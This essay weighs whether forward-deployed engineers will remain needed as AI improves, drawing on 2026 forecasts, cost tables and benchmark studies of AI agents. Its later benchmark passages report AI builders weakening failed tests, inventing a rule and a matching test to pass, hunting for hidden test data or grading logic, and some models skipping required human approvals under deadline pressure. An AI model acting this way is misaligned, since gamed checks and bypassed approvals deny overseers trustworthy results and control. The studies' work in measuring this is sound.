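In *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) accepts that standard products may eventually replace deployment engineers' labour, but warns buyers not to pay as if this had already happened. A company choosing a supplier in 2026 still has to ask who will install the system.

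### Will customers employ the engineers themselves?

Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, thinks the FDE role is valuable but will remain a small part of AI work. In a letter published around the start of June 2026, *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, he predicts far more jobs for AI engineers, who build applications out of AI components and use AI to write code. Companies might accept a few of a supplier's engineers, but most will want many more of their own employees on their projects. Ng's own organisations hire both but employ far more AI engineers.

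Ng's other reason is that customers can become dependent on one supplier. They struggle to find FDEs who are neutral between suppliers, because a supplier sends its engineers to build its own product deeply into the customer's business. Nobody can reliably predict which AI service will be best in a year, so Ng thinks companies should value the freedom to switch.

FDE adverts already make up only about 3 percent of American adverts for AI development jobs, so Ng is predicting that the present balance will last. He also has a commercial interest, since DeepLearning.AI teaches the skills that AI engineers need. Many of these AI engineers would be deployment engineers under another title. Ng expects suppliers to limit how many deployment engineers they employ, but he doesn't expect the work itself to decline.

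Forrester makes a similar forecast and recommends replacing outside engineers with an in-house team. It calls FDEs "training wheels" and expects each in-house team to be responsible for a business result rather than a single project. It suggests that in two years companies count the supplier's engineers in their building and then their own.

The forecast is most convincing for companies like Uber, which already had thousands of engineers. The wholesaler has too few projects to keep a deployment team busy, so it will probably go on hiring outsiders, much as small companies use outside accountants. If large companies do bring the work in-house, they may need more engineers in total, because an in-house engineer can't move to another customer when work runs short.

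### The case that the need will last

Better models make new tasks possible as well as making old ones easier. The wholesaler's engineer left disputes about damaged goods to the clerks because resolving them depended on photographs. Once a model can judge photographs reliably, those disputes become a second project, with new unwritten rules to discover. *The more capable the agent, the more Forward Deployed Engineers you hire* argues that demand will follow the pattern of the 2010s, when companies hired many consultants to install business software and no bust followed. The comparison is imperfect because AI can help with its own deployment, which the business software of the 2010s couldn't do.

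Some of the work also depends on people's authority and trust. The sales manager has to decide whether to open the folder of price agreements, and may agree if a colleague can explain what will happen to the contents. If the agent wrongly credits a customer $30,000, the company needs someone who can answer for the decision to let it issue credits. A more capable AI could advise on both decisions, but the company would still want a person to make them.

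### How cheaper projects could create more work

The wholesaler's agent would take more than two years to recover the $123,000 cost of five engineers for 45 days, so the managers might well reject the project. If AI cuts the labour by three quarters, the project costs about $31,000 and pays for itself in seven months.

Other companies would make the same calculation. Suppose 100 companies in a region go ahead at the old price. The table shows how the total work changes if the lower price attracts many new customers or only some.

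| | Projects | Engineer-days per project | Total engineer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 100 | 225 | 22,500 |
| New price, many new customers | 600 | 56.25 | 33,750 |
| New price, fewer new customers | 300 | 56.25 | 16,875 |

With 600 projects, engineers have 50 percent more work than before, although each project needs a quarter of the labour. With 300, they have 25 percent less. With 400, their total work stays the same because there are four times as many projects as before.

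AI may also save less labour than this. If engineers spend half their time on access, unwritten rules and approvals, an AI that did all the building instantly would only halve the labour per project. In that case 200 projects would be enough to keep the same number of engineers busy. But the number of projects can't grow forever, because companies will eventually run out of tasks worth automating.

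### What AI could already do in 2026

In 2026, researchers tested AI on many of the steps in a deployment, but the tests usually started after someone had chosen the task. Choosing includes turning down bad ideas. The best models can do that when the problem is clear, but it is harder to recognize that a feasible project isn't worth doing. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) asked AI agents to adapt a language model to a customer's needs, and three leading models refused all 60 requests that were impossible to fulfil.

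AI is less dependable at finding out what the customer needs. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recreated a real project in which one engineer took four months to deliver a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries. An AI model played the customer, who began with a vague request but knew 17 requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, found just over 80 percent of the requirements missing from the request, while the average for all 15 models was 60 percent. The best scores may be too low, because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could.

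In their final lists of requirements, the agents also omitted about a fifth of the facts that the simulated customer had disclosed. One agent's list was 82 percent complete but left out the limits on response time, which the finished system had to meet. A list of the wholesaler's rules could be just as complete and still omit the $300 cap on credits.

AI does worse when the requirements are scattered among many people. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which 26 colleagues held pieces of each assignment, and some of the pieces were contradictory. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote code that passed about 63 percent of the tests, but they fully completed fewer than 8 percent of their assignments.

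Many AI agents don't ask clients for missing information. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI could build complete customer-service agents from a company's records, sometimes with a simulated client to question. When only the client knew some of the requirements, builders that asked nothing scored 16 percent on average, and those that asked at least four questions scored 50 percent. One builder searched the records three times for a missing figure and then submitted its work without it, although the client would have supplied it if asked. Simulated clients are also more forthcoming than a sales manager who doesn't want to share a folder.

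Of the steps in deployment, AI is best at building the agent. In Shi and colleagues' test, agents built by Claude Opus 5 handled 73 percent of simulated retail customers correctly, compared with 84 percent for agents built by an expert who already knew all the requirements. Claude Opus 5's builds took less than four hours on average and cost about $42 each. In banking, which had about 25 times as many rules to learn, its agents handled only 6 percent of customers correctly, compared with 80 percent for the expert's agents. On the largest set of bank records, the AI builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest.

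Liu and colleagues also had AI build the database system, and two of eight attempts met all three of the customer's targets. The human engineer's system was better than both, but the closer AI system was only four percentage points less accurate on the main test. Several of the failures had simple causes, such as missing login details, which a person could have provided in minutes.

AI models are also fairly good at setting up the servers and connections that a finished system runs on. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 such tasks with written requirements, and the models completed between 53 and 75 percent. They were much better at repairing a broken setup than at creating a new one.

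*AlphaEval* (2026), a collection of tests based on companies' real needs, says the hardest part of deploying an agent is knowing whether it works. AIs that build agents are unreliable judges of their own work. In six of the builds that Shi and colleagues studied, the AI responded to a failed test by weakening the test instead of fixing its agent. Another AI couldn't find a rule, so it made one up, wrote a test for it and adjusted its agent until the agent passed. This is a good reason for the wholesaler to have a person choose the 500 old disputes and keep the answers away from the AI.

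The evidence on security is mixed. Ding and Zhan tested whether agents would skip a required human approval when told about deadlines, senior managers' wishes and money already spent. Some older, cheaper models often skipped it, but three newer ones asked for approval in all 360 trials. But Shi and colleagues found that AI builders tried to find hidden test data or learn how the grading worked in 17 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the software they used. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of reach. A company should likewise limit what an AI builder can open, even if it is good at asking permission.

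AI has surprising trouble with handovers, given how fluently it writes. Ding and Zhan rejected 31 of 38 deliveries for faults in documentation, cost reports or registration, even though the adapted models had passed their performance tests. Better checklists may fix many of these faults. AI's ability to teach staff is harder to assess, because none of these tests included a clerk who distrusts the agent or approves everything it drafts.

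A finished agent also needs watching, because it may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of single attempts, but it succeeded on all of 20 attempts for 47.5 percent of the tasks. If every task had been equally risky, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so it must have been dependable on nearly half the tasks and poor or erratic on many of the others. An engineer who can tell these groups apart can automate the dependable tasks now. Many of the failures looked like normal completions, so the wholesaler would still need its weekly checks.

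These results suggest that engineers working with AI do better than either working alone. In a small trial within Ding and colleagues' study, one engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 completed 23 of 25 tasks, while the model alone completed 18. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, a one-line hint about how to design a telecoms agent raised the AI builder's score from 31 to 67 percent. A person who knows what to suggest can therefore improve the AI's work a great deal in very little time, so one engineer may be able to supervise several projects.

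### What should someone with a 2027 badge expect?

An engineer who earns the Academy's badge in 2027 will probably spend less time writing connectors and more time deciding what to build and checking the result. In a later piece quoted by Latent Space (2026), Ng says AI engineers need to understand the business and its customers, and to know when to build a quick version for users to try and when to slow down. The Academy's 12-week project lets residents practice these skills, whichever tools they use.

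Knowledge of particular tools will go out of date much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in late September, four days before it announced the Academy. At that pace, many residents will see a new model arrive during their 12 weeks. Retesting their agents with it will be useful practice, because they will have to do the same with every later model. A course focused mostly on Claude's current features would need constant revision, and its graduates would suffer, as many holders of Novell certificates did, if customers moved to another supplier.

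The job title may not last either. Ng expects AI engineering to split into specialities, perhaps including testing AI systems and preparing their data. Latent Space's *Forward Deployed Engineers and the future of software engineering* reports that Natalie Meurer, who leads more than 120 engineers at the customer-service AI company Sierra, sees FDEs and product engineers starting to do the same job. Badge holders could move into any of these roles, since a deployment includes some of each kind of work.

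Deployment engineers will also need to know more than one supplier's models, even if AI does most of the building. When Shi and colleagues let AI builders choose from about 20 models, 96 percent of the builds made with OpenAI's coding tool used an OpenAI model, and 53 percent of those made with Anthropic's used an Anthropic one. The experts chose freely available models far more often. An engineer who has worked only with Claude may not notice when a cheaper model from another company would work as well.
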